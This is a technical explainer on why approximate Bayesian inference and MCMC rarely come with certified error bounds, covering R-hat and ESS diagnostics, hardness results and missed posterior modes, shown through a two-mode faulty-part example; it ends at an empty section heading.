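# Why approximate Bayesian inference rarely comes with a certified error bound, and how to judge safety claims that rest on it

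## What a certified error bound is and what approximate inference offers instead

Bayesian inference expresses uncertainty about unknown quantities as a probability distribution and revises that distribution as data arrive. The analyst begins with a prior, the distribution over the unknowns before seeing the data, and a likelihood, which gives the probability of the data under each possible value of the unknowns. Bayes' theorem combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over the unknowns given the data. Epidemiologists use posteriors to estimate how fast a disease spreads, and engineers use them to judge how likely a component is to fail.

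Analysts can compute the posterior exactly only for small or specially built models. For other models they use approximate inference, meaning any method that returns random draws or a simpler distribution in place of the exact posterior. A small error is often harmless, but when a decision rests on one computed probability, whoever relies on it needs to know how far off it could be. Approximate inference seldom provides a certified error bound, which is a number the user can compute from the information they have, together with a proof that the error of this particular run is no larger. The proof may allow a small, stated probability of failure.

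### A posterior with two modes

Before inspection, a machine part has a hidden fault with probability 0.1. An inspector finds nothing, which happens with 9% of faulty parts and 99% of sound ones. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.009 for a faulty part and 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 for a sound one. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.9, gives the probabilities after inspection, which are 0.01 for a fault and 0.99 for none. The sum is the normalising constant, also called the evidence.

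Now let θ be the peak load on the part, in some unit. For a sound part θ follows N(0,1), the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and for a faulty part it follows N(12,1). The posterior for θ is then

0.99 N(0,1) + 0.01 N(12,1),

and harm occurs when θ exceeds 9. This posterior has two modes, meaning regions of high probability with a region of very low probability between them. A faulty part goes over 9 with probability 0.99865 and a sound one with probability of about 10⁻¹⁹, so the true harm probability is about 0.00999.

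If the inference software returns N(0,1), that approximation has the right shape for 99% of the posterior but gives a harm probability near 10⁻¹⁹, which is too low by a factor of almost 10¹⁷.

### Why the exact posterior is out of reach

For unknowns θ and data y, the general formula is

$$p(\theta \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \int p(y \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta .$$

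For any one value of the unknowns, the numerator of Bayes' rule takes one evaluation of the prior and one of the likelihood. The denominator, Z, sums or integrates the product of the two over every possible value of the unknowns. *A Global Lipschitz Stability Perspective for Understanding Approximate Approaches* (Wang and Gorodetsky, 2025) defines Z as the expected density of the data under the prior. The sum has two terms if there is one possible fault and 2⁵⁰, about 10¹⁵, if there are fifty. For twenty continuous unknowns, a grid with ten points along each has 10²⁰ points.

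Without Z, an analyst can still compare two values of θ, since Z cancels from the ratio, but cannot tell what share of the posterior probability lies near either. In the example, evaluating the numerator everywhere from −5 to 5 gives the shape of N(0,1) to within one part in ten million. That shape would be practically the same if the far mode held half of the posterior probability.

Many users write a probabilistic program instead of these formulas. This is an ordinary program with two extra instructions, one that draws a random value and one that conditions on a datum. The faulty part example takes four lines, which draw whether the fault exists, draw the load accordingly, condition on a clean inspection, and return the load. The draws define the prior, and each conditioning instruction multiplies the weight of the current run by the likelihood of the datum. The posterior is the distribution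 of the returned value over all possible runs, with each run counted in proportion to its weight. A program with loops can have infinitely many possible runs, so even a few lines of code can define a posterior that can't be computed by enumerating every run.

The approximate methods fall into four families. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) runs a random walk through the space of unknowns and keeps the points it visits as draws. The rules for each step make the posterior the walk's long-run distribution, and they need only ratios of the numerator, so Z cancels. Variational inference chooses a manageable class of distributions, such as all bell curves, and searches it for the member closest to the posterior. This search is fast, but even the closest member may be a poor match.

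Sequential Monte Carlo moves weighted points through a series of distributions, from one that is easy to sample, often the prior, to the posterior. As it goes, it copies points with large weights and drops points with small ones. Amortized inference trains a neural network once, on data simulated from the model. The network then returns an approximate posterior for any new observation in a single pass.

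### Measuring the error

Here π denotes the posterior and q the approximation. The narrowest measure of error compares the expectation of a single function h of the unknowns under q with its expectation under π. If h equals 1 when θ exceeds 9 and 0 otherwise, these expectations are the two harm probabilities.

A distance covers many functions at once. In *Fundamentals of Stein's method* (2011) several distances share one form, the largest error over a class 𝓗 of test functions:

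$$d_{\mathcal H}(q,\pi)=\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\left|\int h\,dq-\int h\,d\pi\right|.$$

If 𝓗 consists of all functions that equal 1 on some event and 0 off it, the result is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that q and π give to the same event. If 𝓗 consists of all functions that change by at most one unit per unit of distance, the result is the Wasserstein-1 distance. Madras and Sezer (2010), in *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence*, define this distance equivalently as the smallest average gap between a draw from q and a draw from π over all ways of pairing them up.

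The KL divergence does not have this form. It is the expected log ratio of the two densities, taken under the first of them:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)=\int q(\theta)\,\log\frac{q(\theta)}{\pi(\theta)}\,d\theta .$$

Swapping q and π changes its value, sometimes a great deal.

Total variation distance is the natural choice for a claim about harm because it bounds the difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event (Gibbs and Su, 2002, *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*). KL divergence bounds this difference indirectly, since twice the square of the total variation distance is at most the KL divergence, an inequality that Gibbs and Su credit to Kullback.

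Wasserstein distance gives no such bound on its own. If one distribution lies entirely at 9 and another entirely at 9.001, the Wasserstein distance between them is 0.001, but the probability of exceeding 9 is 0 under the first and 1 under the second. The analyst can get a bound only by leaving a margin, for example by comparing the probability that π exceeds 9 with the probability that q exceeds 3. When draws from the two are paired as closely as possible and the draw from π exceeds 9, either its partner from q exceeds 3 or the two are at least 6 apart. If the average gap is 0.12, pairs are that far apart at most 2% of the time, so the probability of exceeding 9 under π is at most the probability of exceeding 3 under q plus 0.02.

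For q = N(0,1) and the two-mode posterior, the numbers come out as follows.

| Measure | Value | What the value alone proves about the harm probability |
|---|---|---|
| Error of one expectation (harm) | 0.00999 | Its exact size, for this event only |
| Total variation | 0.01 | At most 0.01 |
| KL divergence, approximation to target | 0.01 | At most 0.071 |
| KL divergence, target to approximation | 0.66 | At most 0.58 |
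| Wasserstein-1 | 0.12 | At most 0.021 with a margin of 6, nothing without one |

Every bound in the last column is correct, and a regulator who tolerates a harm probability of 0.1 could accept most of them. None would be useful to a regulator who tolerates only 10⁻⁶, because an absolute error bound larger than that can't show that the probability of harm is below the limit.

A small total variation distance does not guarantee a small error in the average of a quantity that has no upper limit. Madras and Sezer put probability 1/n on the point n and the rest on 0. As n grows, the total variation distance between this distribution and one wholly at 0 shrinks to zero, but their means always differ by 1. An expected cost in money could therefore stay wrong by the same amount however small the total variation error became. If a loss lies between 0 and L, however, the error in the expected loss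 is at most L times the total variation distance.

### Four kinds of assurance

In practice nobody knows π, so we can't fill in the table above for a real model. An analyst can have some assurance about its values, but assurances vary greatly in strength.

The most common substitute for a certified error bound is a limit theorem, also called an asymptotic guarantee, which states that the error goes to zero as the number of steps or points grows. Standard MCMC and sequential Monte Carlo methods have one under mild conditions. A chain that spends its first 10³⁰ steps around 0 and only then finds the mode at 12 still satisfies the theorem. The difference between a limit theorem and an error bound matters outside statistics because *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) allows an asymptotic guarantee alongside proof certificates and probabilistic bounds.

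Other theorems do bound the error after a finite run, but with constants that nobody knows. For Markov chains the usual form is C·rⁿ, where n is the number of steps and r is below 1. Madras and Sezer observe that such a bound exists under fairly general conditions, but that finding C and r explicitly can be intricate. With C = 10, the bound falls to 0.01 after 66 steps if r = 0.9, but after about 690,000 if r = 0.99999. Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel (2018), in *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time*, give the example of a user who may not know whether a chain on 2¹⁰⁰ states gets close to its target in 1,000 steps or in 2⁵⁰.

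Sometimes the unknown constant is the quantity the user wants to estimate. Dagum and Chavez (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, discuss a theorem that gives a sufficient number of simulations for a given accuracy. That number is finite only if the probability being estimated is not zero, and deciding whether that probability is zero is computationally intractable in general.

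A bound counts as certified only if it can be computed, with no unknowns left in it. The faulty part example shows how such a bound can arise. Suppose an analyst has worked through the case where the part is sound but not the case where it is faulty. The faulty case has prior probability 0.1, and the likelihood of a clean inspection cannot exceed 1, so it adds at most 0.1 to the numerator. Even if all of that went to harm, the harm probability could not exceed 0.1 / (0.891 + 0.1), or about 0.101. This bound is ten times the true value, but it holds whatever the analyst would find in the faulty case.

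Beutner and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming*, automate accounting of this general kind. Their tool, GuBPI, works with intervals of random values instead of single draws and returns a lower and an upper bound on the posterior. They prove that the true posterior always lies between the two and that the bounds converge to it. The second half of that result is again a limit theorem, this time about the width of the bounds: whatever GuBPI returns is valid at any moment, but it may be too wide to use. (The statement that a probability lies between 0 and 1 is a valid certificate too.)

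Such bounds can reveal errors that other software misses. *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* (2024) reuses an example from Beutner and colleagues in which Pyro, a widely used inference tool, gives a wrong answer for a program with loops, and the guaranteed bounds show that the answer is wrong.

Some computable bounds hold only with a stated probability. artint.info's *Probabilistic Inference*, a section of an online textbook, lists these separately from guaranteed bounds and puts variational inference in a third group, best-effort methods. Hoeffding's inequality is the standard example of a probabilistic bound. If N independent draws come from the posterior, the fraction that fall in an event differs from the event's true probability by more than ε with probability at most 2·exp(−2Nε²). For ε = 0.001 and a failure probability of one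 in a million, about 7.3 million draws suffice. If those draws come from N(0,1) instead, the bound applies to the probability of harm under N(0,1), not under the posterior.

A diagnostic is a statistic, such as the disagreement between two runs, that the user computes from the output to look for errors. It is weaker than any of these bounds. A bad value is evidence of an error, but the error can be large even when the value is good. In the two-mode example, a run that starts near 0 and stays there produces practically the same output whether or not a mode exists at 12, so no statistic of that output can distinguish the two cases. Bhatnagar and colleagues proved that testing a chain for convergence is computationally hard in general, whichever diagnostic one uses.

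For Bayesian learning from data that arrive in sequence, Wang and Gorodetsky find that rigorous error analysis remains limited and mostly concerns the limiting behavior of particular methods. Their own framework provides bounds for finite runs, some of which a user can estimate in many practical settings. But those bounds depend on the error of each update relative to an exact update, which they acknowledge is normally infeasible to compute. Certifying the result of a run therefore requires a certified bound on the error at every step.

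### Why no method is fast and certified for every model

One possible fault gives two cases to work through, and n possible faults give 2ⁿ. Complexity theory gives strong reason to think that no method can quickly produce a proven answer for every model.

The classic results concern belief networks, also called Bayesian networks. A belief network is a directed graph with one random variable at each node and a table of that variable's probabilities for each setting of its parents. Cooper (1990), in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks*, proved that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard. An algorithm that solved every case in polynomial time (time that grows like a fixed power of the problem's size) could therefore be used to solve a huge class of other problems in polynomial time. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for those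 problems, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

Huggins (2013) gives the reason in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*. A belief network can encode Boolean satisfiability, the problem of whether some assignment of true and false to n variables makes a logical formula true. Each variable is set by a fair coin flip, and further nodes evaluate the formula. The probability that the last node is true is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ⁿ, so knowing whether it is zero is enough to decide whether the formula can be satisfied.

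Dagum and Luby (1993) showed in *Approximating probabilistic inference in Bayesian belief networks is NP-hard* that approximating a conditional probability is NP-hard as well, even when the user asks only for an absolute error below 0.5. Always answering 0.5 guarantees an error of at most 0.5, so their result covers any guaranteed improvement on a blind guess. The hardness of exact inference doesn't by itself imply that approximation is hard, because with 100 variables it can depend on a probability as small as 10⁻³⁰, which an approximation could ignore.

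This is because the approximation could be used to solve the formula one variable at a time. We condition the network on the formula being true and approximate the probability that the first variable is true. If the variable is true in every solution, the exact answer is 1 and the approximation must be above 0.5. If it is false in every solution, the approximation must be below 0.5. If it is true in some solutions and false in others, either setting still leads to a solution. We set the variable to true if the approximation is above 0.5 and to false otherwise, add that setting to the conditions, and repeat for the next variable. After n rounds, the procedure has found a solution if one exists, and checking it is quick.

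The difficulty comes entirely from conditioning on the data. Without conditioning, one could run the network forward many times, count how often the event occurs, and bound the error with Hoeffding's inequality. But perhaps only one forward run in 2ⁿ agrees with the data. Huggins explains that Dagum and Luby showed that randomised algorithms that succeed only with high probability don't avoid the problem either, under an assumption about randomised computation that complexity theorists widely accept.

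Models with continuous variables are no easier. In *Inference in Hybrid Networks*, Lerner and Parr (2013) studied networks that mix discrete switches with Gaussian variables, as in the faulty-part example. Their proof builds on the subset-sum problem of deciding whether some subset of n whole numbers adds up to exactly a target L. For each number, a fair coin determines whether it is added to a running total, and each step adds a tiny amount of Gaussian noise. A last coin, B, determines whether the observed value comes from the total or from a decoy Gaussian centred √(2n) below L. The observed value is L.

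The decoy gives this observation a density proportional to e⁻ⁿ. A subset that sums to L contributes a larger density, on the order of 2⁻ⁿ. If no subset sums to L, every total differs from L by at least 1, and the density falls to the order of e⁻ᶜⁿ, where C depends on the noise level and Lerner and Parr can make it as large as they like. The posterior probability that the observation came from the total is therefore close to 1 if such a subset exists and close to 0 if none does, so any method with a guaranteed error below 0.5 would solve the puzzle. The distribution of the total is a mixture of up to 2ⁿ bell curves, and the answer depends on whether one of them is centered exactly at L. This is like the two-mode example, except that the far mode is much harder to find.

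All of these are worst-case results. They rule out a method that is fast and certified for every model, but a particular model may still be easy, and some classes are. Huggins describes a later algorithm by Dagum and Luby that approximates conditional probabilities in polynomial time, with a guarantee. It requires that the ratio between the largest and smallest values of any entry in the network's tables, as the parents' values vary, grow at most polynomially with the size of the network. The satisfiability construction breaks that condition because the probabilities at its logic nodes jump between 0 and 1, and Huggins concludes that near-determinism is what makes inference hard. *A randomized approximation algorithm for probabilistic inference on Bayesian belief networks* presents Chavez and Cooper's BN-RAS, which analyses the network before the run and computes how long it must simulate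 to reach a chosen error with high probability. That time can be far too long for some networks, but the user learns this in advance.

Lerner and Parr found that sampling and MCMC both do badly in fault diagnosis because faults are improbable and the methods rarely draw them. Their alternative uses what engineers know about faults to list combinations of them in order of prior probability, so that "no fault" comes first and single faults soon after. For the faulty part, this finds N(12,1) at the second step. It works because the model contains an explicit switch for the fault. A posterior over continuous parameters alone can have a distant mode with no corresponding switch in the model, which leaves the method no combinations to list.

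## Running MCMC and reading its convergence diagnostics

Analysts often approximate a posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk whose long-run distribution is the posterior. Each point of the walk, or chain, depends only on the point before it. A run stops after thousands or millions of steps, and the user has to judge from the output whether that was enough.

### How a Metropolis chain works

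The Metropolis algorithm is the oldest rule for choosing the next point. From the current point θ it proposes a candidate θ′ by adding a random step, say a draw from N(0,1). It moves to the candidate with probability

$$\min\left(1,\;\frac{p(y\mid\theta')\,p(\theta')}{p(y\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}\right)$$

and otherwise stays at θ and records θ again. In the two-mode example, a chain at θ = 1 always accepts a step to 0, where the density is higher, and accepts a step to 2 with probability e^−1.5, or about 0.22.

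The rule works because, once the chain's position follows the posterior π, probability flows equally in both directions between any two points. Suppose the algorithm proposes θ′ from θ with the same probability s as θ from θ′. The flow from θ to θ′ is s·π(θ)·min(1, π(θ′)/π(θ)), which equals s times the smaller of π(θ) and π(θ′). The flow back is the same, so the distribution doesn't change. A chain that starts from a different distribution approaches the posterior in the limit, provided it can reach every region.

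Convergence can be very slow. To get from 0 to 12, the chain has to cross a region where the density falls to about three billionths of its peak, and it almost always turns back.

### Burn-in, effective sample size and standard error

The early points of a chain depend more on where it started than on the posterior. In the two-mode example, a chain started at −20 accepts nearly every step toward 0 and rejects nearly every step away from it, so it moves inward by about 0.4 per step and arrives after about 50 steps. Users discard this early stretch, called burn-in or warm-up. They generally don't know how long it should be, so they pick a length and then inspect the remaining points.

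Successive points of a chain resemble each other, and N of them carry less information than N independent draws. If ρ_t is the correlation between points t steps apart, the effective sample size for the mean is

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{N}{1+2\sum_{t\ge 1}\rho_t}.$$

If ρ_t = 0.9^t, the denominator is 19, and 4,000 draws are equivalent to about 210 independent ones. The Monte Carlo standard error is the standard deviation of the quantity divided by the square root of its ESS. For a harm probability near 0.01, an ESS of 400 gives a standard error of 0.005, half the probability being estimated. Reducing the standard error to 0.001 requires an ESS of about 9,900.

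ESS depends on the quantity being estimated. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019) point out in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* that the same run can be efficient for the mean and poor for the tails. They recommend reporting a bulk-ESS for the center of the distribution and a tail-ESS, which is the smaller of the ESS values for the 5% and 95% quantiles. In the two-mode example, those quantiles are near −1.6 and 1.7, both inside the near mode, so even the tail-ESS does not measure how well the run sampled the region around 12.

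The estimated standard error can be 0 even when the estimate is badly wrong. If no draw exceeds 9, the estimated harm probability is 0, and so is its estimated standard error, because every draw agrees. Vehtari and colleagues use a beta distribution for the uncertainty of quantiles, so the uncertainty doesn't shrink to 0 in this case. With 4,000 effective draws and none above 9, their method gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.00075 on the harm probability. The true probability is 13 times that. The bound fails because, like Hoeffding's inequality, it holds only for draws from the posterior.

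### What R-hat measures

The usual safeguard is to run several chains from different starting points and see whether they agree. R-hat, which Gelman and Rubin introduced in 1992, puts a number on the agreement. Let there be M chains with N draws each, and let chain m have mean θ̄_m and variance s_m². With θ̄ the mean of all the draws, the between-chain and within-chain variances are

$$B=\frac{N}{M-1}\sum_{m}(\bar\theta_m-\bar\theta)^2,\qquad W=\frac1M\sum_m s_m^2,$$

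and R-hat is

$$\hat R=\sqrt{\frac{\frac{N-1}{N}W+\frac1N B}{W}}.$$

Current software first splits each chain in half and treats the halves as separate chains, so that drift within a chain shows up as a difference between its halves.

Suppose three chains in the two-mode example settle near 0 and one settles near 12. Of the eight half-chains, six have mean 0 and two have mean 12, which makes B/N about 31, W about 1 and R-hat about 5.6. The high R-hat is a correct warning, because the pooled draws would give a harm probability near 0.25 instead of 0.01. Pooling counts each chain equally, regardless of how much probability its mode has. The ESS of Vehtari and colleagues, which combines information within and between chains, would fall to about two, the number of modes found.

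If all four chains settle near 0, R-hat is 1.00. The probability of this depends on where the chains start. If the user draws the starting points from the prior, each chain has a one-in-ten chance of starting in the far mode, so all four miss it with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

R-hat had weaknesses even as a measure of agreement between chains, and Vehtari and colleagues fixed two of them. The older R-hat compares chain means against a typical variance, so it stays near 1 when the chains share a mean but differ in spread. It also fails for distributions with infinite variance, because the huge within-chain variance hides any difference in location. They ran 1,000 simulations of four chains with 1,000 draws each, giving one chain a third of the variance of the others. In a second set, they drew from the Cauchy distribution, whose variance is infinite, and shifted one chain by two units.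 The older R-hat detected neither problem.

Their version replaces each draw by its rank r among all S pooled draws and converts the rank to a normal score,

$$z=\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{r-3/8}{S+1/4}\right),$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. (Their 2019 preprint has a minus sign in the denominator, an error the journal later corrected.) Ranks always have a finite variance, so a shifted Cauchy chain now shows up. To find differences in spread, they "fold" the draws by taking each one's distance from the median, and compute R-hat on the ranks of those distances as well. The user reports the larger of the two values.

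Vehtari and colleagues also tightened the threshold from 1.1 to 1.01 because they had seen R-hat fall below 1.1 well before convergence. They recommend at least four chains and an ESS above 400. *Convergence fragility in probit Bayesian kernel machine regression* (2026), a simulation study of a model for environmental mixtures, applies these limits. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) still gives 1.1 as the typical criterion and 1.05 as the stringent one.

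No threshold changes what R-hat compares. The posterior density does not appear anywhere in the formula, and the astronomy textbook notes that the diagnostic only sets the chains against each other. Matsui Smola (2026), in *MCMC Can See Can't See*, a preprint, writes this as an identity. If δ_i is the error of chain i, meaning the difference between its distribution and the posterior, and δ̄ is the average of these errors over C chains, then

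$$\frac1C\sum_i\|\delta_i\|^2=\|\bar\delta\|^2+\frac1C\sum_i\|\delta_i-\bar\delta\|^2 .$$

The left side is the average squared error. On the right, the last term is the disagreement between chains and the other is the error they all share. R-hat can detect only the disagreement.

R-hat can still be evidence about the target if the starting points are spread widely enough. In that case, the pooled variance in the numerator overestimates the posterior variance while W, the within-chain variance, underestimates it, so their ratio falls toward 1 as the run proceeds. *Rank-Normalization, Folding, and Localization* (Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues, 2021, corrected journal version) states that, for this to hold, the starting distributions and all intermediate ones must be more spread out than the posterior. A user who doesn't know how far the posterior extends can't check this condition.

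*The MCMC convergence graph* (2026) refines R-hat by computing it for every pair of chains and linking the pairs whose value lies below a threshold, which groups the chains by the region they explore. In its illustration, six chains split into a group of two and a group of four. These groups are much more informative than one large R-hat, but they still cannot reveal a region that no chain entered.

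### Runs that pass every check and are wrong

Matsui Smola tests these diagnostics on a target that is an equal mixture of two ten-dimensional bell curves with centers 16 standard deviations apart. Four chains of 20,000 steps use the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), which shifts each proposal toward higher density, adds noise, and then applies an accept-or-reject step. Over 30 repetitions, the largest R-hat was 1.0023 and the smallest ESS of any coordinate was 4,858. Both easily meet the limits that Matsui Smola takes as typical practice, an R-hat below 1.01 and an ESS above 200, yet every chain missed half of the target.

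The experiment is less damning than it looks, because all four chains started in the same mode, contrary to the advice to spread out the starting points. If each chain had started in either mode at random, all four would have shared a mode in only one run out of eight, and R-hat would have exposed the problem in the rest. But starting chains this way requires knowing roughly where the second mode is. The MALA result shows what happens when the user doesn't know, though it is little evidence of how often this occurs in applied work.

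In *Convergence of Independence Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms in High Dimensions*, Brown (2026) obtains a stronger result for independence Metropolis-Hastings, which many people use to correct the output of variational inference or of a generative model. This sampler draws every candidate from the same distribution q, wherever the chain is, and accepts a move from θ to θ′ with probability min(1, w(θ′)/w(θ)), where w = π/q.

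The proof compares two samplers run on the same random numbers. One targets the posterior π, and the other targets a distribution ν whose weights are proportional to those of π except on some set B. As long as no candidate lands in B, the two samplers make the same decisions and produce the same output, so any diagnostic computed from that output gives the same result for both. If the run for ν is accurate and passes, the run for π also passes, but its averages approximate those of ν, not π. The probability of such a false pass is at least the probability that the ν run passes, minus the probability that it is inaccurate, minus the probability that some candidate lands in B. Brown shows that for R-hat the probability of a false pass tends to 1 in a sequence of growing problems where the chains converge to ν and the candidates almost never reach B.

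In the two-mode example, let q be N(0,1), as if a variational method had found only the near mode. The weight is then 0.99 + 0.01·e^(12θ−72), which is practically constant up to θ = 5. At each step, the chance that the sampler's accept-or-reject decision differs from the one it would make if the target were N(0,1) is below one in a billion. So with probability above 99%, four chains of a million steps return exactly the numbers they would return for N(0,1), which are four million independent draws with an R-hat of 1.000 and an estimated harm probability of 0.

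No realistic amount of extra computing would help. Brown also proves a lower bound on the error of a finite run, based on the chance that the chain has never proposed a point in a given region. Here q gives the region above 9 a probability of about 10⁻¹⁹, so the error in the harm probability stays near 0.01 until the run approaches 10¹⁹ steps. Even without a separate mode, if q has the right shape but is shifted by one standard deviation in each of 100 coordinates, Brown's formula gives a run length of about e⁵⁰, or 5 × 10²¹, steps.

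A large ESS can't make up for an error of this kind. Matsui Smola proposes translating the undetected bias into the number of independent posterior draws that would have the same mean-squared error. In the two-mode example, missing the far mode causes an error of 0.00999 in the harm probability, which is the standard error of about 99 independent draws. The four million draws therefore estimate that probability no more accurately than about 99 independent draws would.

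### Why a longer checklist doesn't certify convergence

Matsui Smola proves that no finite number of monitored quantities is enough to close the gap, even under generous conditions. Suppose the user monitors m functions of θ and knows the exact average of each, both under the chain's current distribution and under the posterior. The checklist passes if the two averages agree for every function.

The proof constructs a distribution Q that differs from the posterior but gives the same average for each of the m monitored functions, so it passes. Let h be a function that is constant on each of m + 2 separate regions with positive posterior probability, and zero elsewhere. The m + 2 constants must satisfy m + 1 linear equations, which require h and its product with each monitored function to average to zero under the posterior. Because there are more unknowns than equations, there is always a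 solution other than h = 0, and it can be scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Multiplying the posterior by 1 + s·h, for some s between 0 and 1, then gives Q.

If we monitor only the mean of N(0,1), three regions are enough: below −1, between −1 and 1, and above 1. Setting h to 1 on the outer regions and −0.465 on the middle one satisfies both equations. With s = 0.9, the probability of lying more than one unit from 0 rises from 0.32 to 0.60, while the mean stays at 0. Monitoring the variance too would expose this Q, but with four regions we could construct another Q that matches both the mean and the variance.

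We still need a chain that produces Q. At each step, the chain jumps to a fresh draw from the posterior with probability ρ and otherwise stays where it is. This chain converges to the posterior. If it starts from Q, its distribution after t steps is a mixture of Q, with weight (1−ρ)^t, and the posterior. It therefore passes the checklist at every step, even though its distribution never exactly equals the posterior.

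That chain would cause a practitioner little trouble, because its draws repeat so often that an ESS of 400 over four chains requires about 200 fresh draws per chain, and by then the weight of Q is around e⁻²⁰⁰. Matsui Smola extends the theorem to a finite number of averages over whole paths, but these are also exact averages, not noisy estimates from one run. So the theorem rules out any proof of the form "these m averages agree, hence the chain has converged". Brown's coupling better shows what can go wrong with actual output.

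Matsui Smola also derives a bound that does hold, given more information. Its error measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the largest error in an expectation over a class of smooth test functions. The error splits into a part that the checklist measures and a part at right angles to it. If M bounds the measured part and U the unmeasured part, both with a stated failure probability, then

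$$\mathrm{MMD}\le\sqrt{M^2+U^2}$$

at every time the user looks, so the user may stop as soon as the right side is small enough.

Both terms need something that MCMC doesn't supply. To compute M, the user must know the posterior averages of the monitored functions with a known error, for example from independent posterior draws. To compute U, the user must assume a limit on how far the starting distribution π₀ lies from the posterior π. One version limits the average of (π₀/π − 1)² under the posterior, and Matsui Smola calls the square root of that average the radius. In the two-mode example, starting from N(0,1) gives a radius of 0.1, but the radius would be 1,000 if the near mode held only a millionth of the posterior. An analyst who assumes a radius of 0.1 has therefore already assumed that the near mode holds 99% of the probability, which the bound was supposed to help establish.

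The experiments also show how much computation the bound needs. On five regression posteriors with known answers, Matsui Smola ran 16,384 chains per repetition and used 65,536 independent posterior draws. The bound fell below 0.10 in every repetition when the program also received the exact covariance of the test functions, but stayed near 0.37 when it had to estimate that covariance. With four chains, on another set of posteriors, the allowance for noise between chains was 2.44 by itself, above the MMD's maximum of 1.41 in that setting. Getting the allowance below 0.10 would take more than 2,300 chains. In tests with a deliberately wrong radius, the supposed bounds fell below the true error on three of the targets.

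### Why testing convergence is hard even with the transition rule in hand

Perhaps the user should examine the sampler as well as its output. Bhatnagar and colleagues study a diagnostic that receives the full transition rule, as a circuit that turns the current state and some random bits into the next state. The diagnostic must accept if the chain is within total variation distance 1/8 of its long-run distribution at time t, and reject if the chain is still more than 3/8 away at a later time ct. It may give either answer in the cases between. In two of their three problems, the diagnostic also receives a correct upper limit on the mixing time and may run for a time polynomial in that limit.

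If the user fixes the starting state, the problem is SZK-hard. SZK (statistical zero knowledge) is the class of problems for which a prover with unlimited computing power can convince a randomized checker that the answer is yes while revealing practically nothing else. Complexity theorists believe that these problems cannot in general be solved in polynomial time. A central example is deciding whether two programs that print random strings have nearly the same output distribution or very different ones.

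Bhatnagar and colleagues turn that question into one about convergence. Their chain's state is a string and a counter from 1 to m. At each step, the chain redraws the string from the first program if the counter is 1, redraws it from the second if the counter is 2, and otherwise keeps it. It then picks a new counter value at random. The counter starts at 1, so the first string comes from the first program, while in the long run half of the strings come from each. If the programs have nearly identical output distributions, the chain has mixed after one step. If their outputs never overlap and m is 1,000, the chain's distance from its long-run distribution is still 0.41 after 100 steps. A reliable convergence test would therefore distinguish these two cases.

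Deciding whether a chain has converged is coNP-hard if it must converge from every starting state. The class coNP contains the problems in which a "no" answer has a short proof that anyone can check quickly. One example is deciding whether a logical formula has no satisfying assignment, where a single satisfying assignment proves that the answer is "no". Here the chain moves among all assignments to n variables by flipping one variable at a time. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the chain mixes in roughly n·log n steps, but if a satisfying assignment exists, the chain almost always stays put once it is there.

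The trap matters less to a user than one might expect from the hardness class, because it holds an exponentially small share of the long-run probability. A chain that starts elsewhere can miss it with almost no loss of accuracy. SZK-hardness is the more relevant finding for someone who runs a sampler from a known start.

Without any limit on the mixing time, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The states of the chain are now the possible memory contents of such a computer. The chain moves readily between successive contents, and between the rejecting state and the start, but only very rarely between the rejecting state and the accepting one. If the computation accepts, the easy moves connect the start to the accepting state and the chain mixes quickly. Otherwise the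 chain mixes slowly, because it can get from the start to the accepting state only through the rare move. Deciding how fast the chain mixes therefore amounts to determining whether the computation accepts.

According to Matsui Smola's summary, Asmussen, Glynn and Thorisson showed much earlier, in *Stationarity detection in the initial transient problem* (1992), that no single method can detect stationarity from finite output alone for all convergent chains on a countably infinite set of states. Their theorem covers all such chains, while Matsui Smola's holds for a fixed target.

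### When a single path is enough

A single path yields a confidence interval for the mixing time, even with no bound on that time known beforehand, if the chain is reversible and has a finite set of states that the user knows completely. A chain is reversible if, in the long run, it moves from any state A to any state B as often as from B to A, as Metropolis chains do. The user counts how often the path moves from each state to each other state and uses the counts to estimate the transition probabilities. Standard inequalities bound the error in these estimates.

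The user computes the spectral gap from the estimated table and can use matrix algebra to bound how far an error in the table could shift the gap. The chain comes within total variation distance 1/4 of the target in at most ln(4/p)/gap steps, where p is the smallest long-run probability of any state.

The number of steps needed to bound the mixing time from above grows with 1/p. If a state has a long-run probability p of one in a million, the chain may leave it after one step, or it may enter a billion times less often and stay for a billion steps at a time. The mixing times in these two cases are very different, but a path that never visits the state can't show which case holds. A path much shorter than a million steps therefore can't give a useful upper limit on the mixing time.

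For Bayesian posteriors, this requires a very long path. The smallest state probability is at most one divided by the number of states, so a model with fifty possible faults, and 2⁵⁰ combinations of them, needs a path of at least about 10¹⁵ steps. With the same number of evaluations, the user could sum the numerator of Bayes' rule over all the combinations and compute the exact posterior. The long path is also why the method doesn't conflict with the hardness results of Bhatnagar and colleagues, whose chains can have 2ⁿ states but a description of length only polynomial in n. A posterior over continuous parameters has no smallest state probability, so the counting argument gives no interval for it.

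## Finding posterior modes the sampler never visited

In the two-mode example, a Metropolis chain that starts near 0 and proposes N(0,1) steps is distributed approximately as N(0,1) within a few dozen steps, but it then needs more than a hundred million steps on average to reach the mode at 12. This is called metastability, which means that a chain reaches equilibrium inside one mode long before it crosses to another. The output before the crossing looks stationary, as it did for the trapped chains in Matsui Smola's experiment, because the chain has converged within its mode.

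### How long a crossing takes

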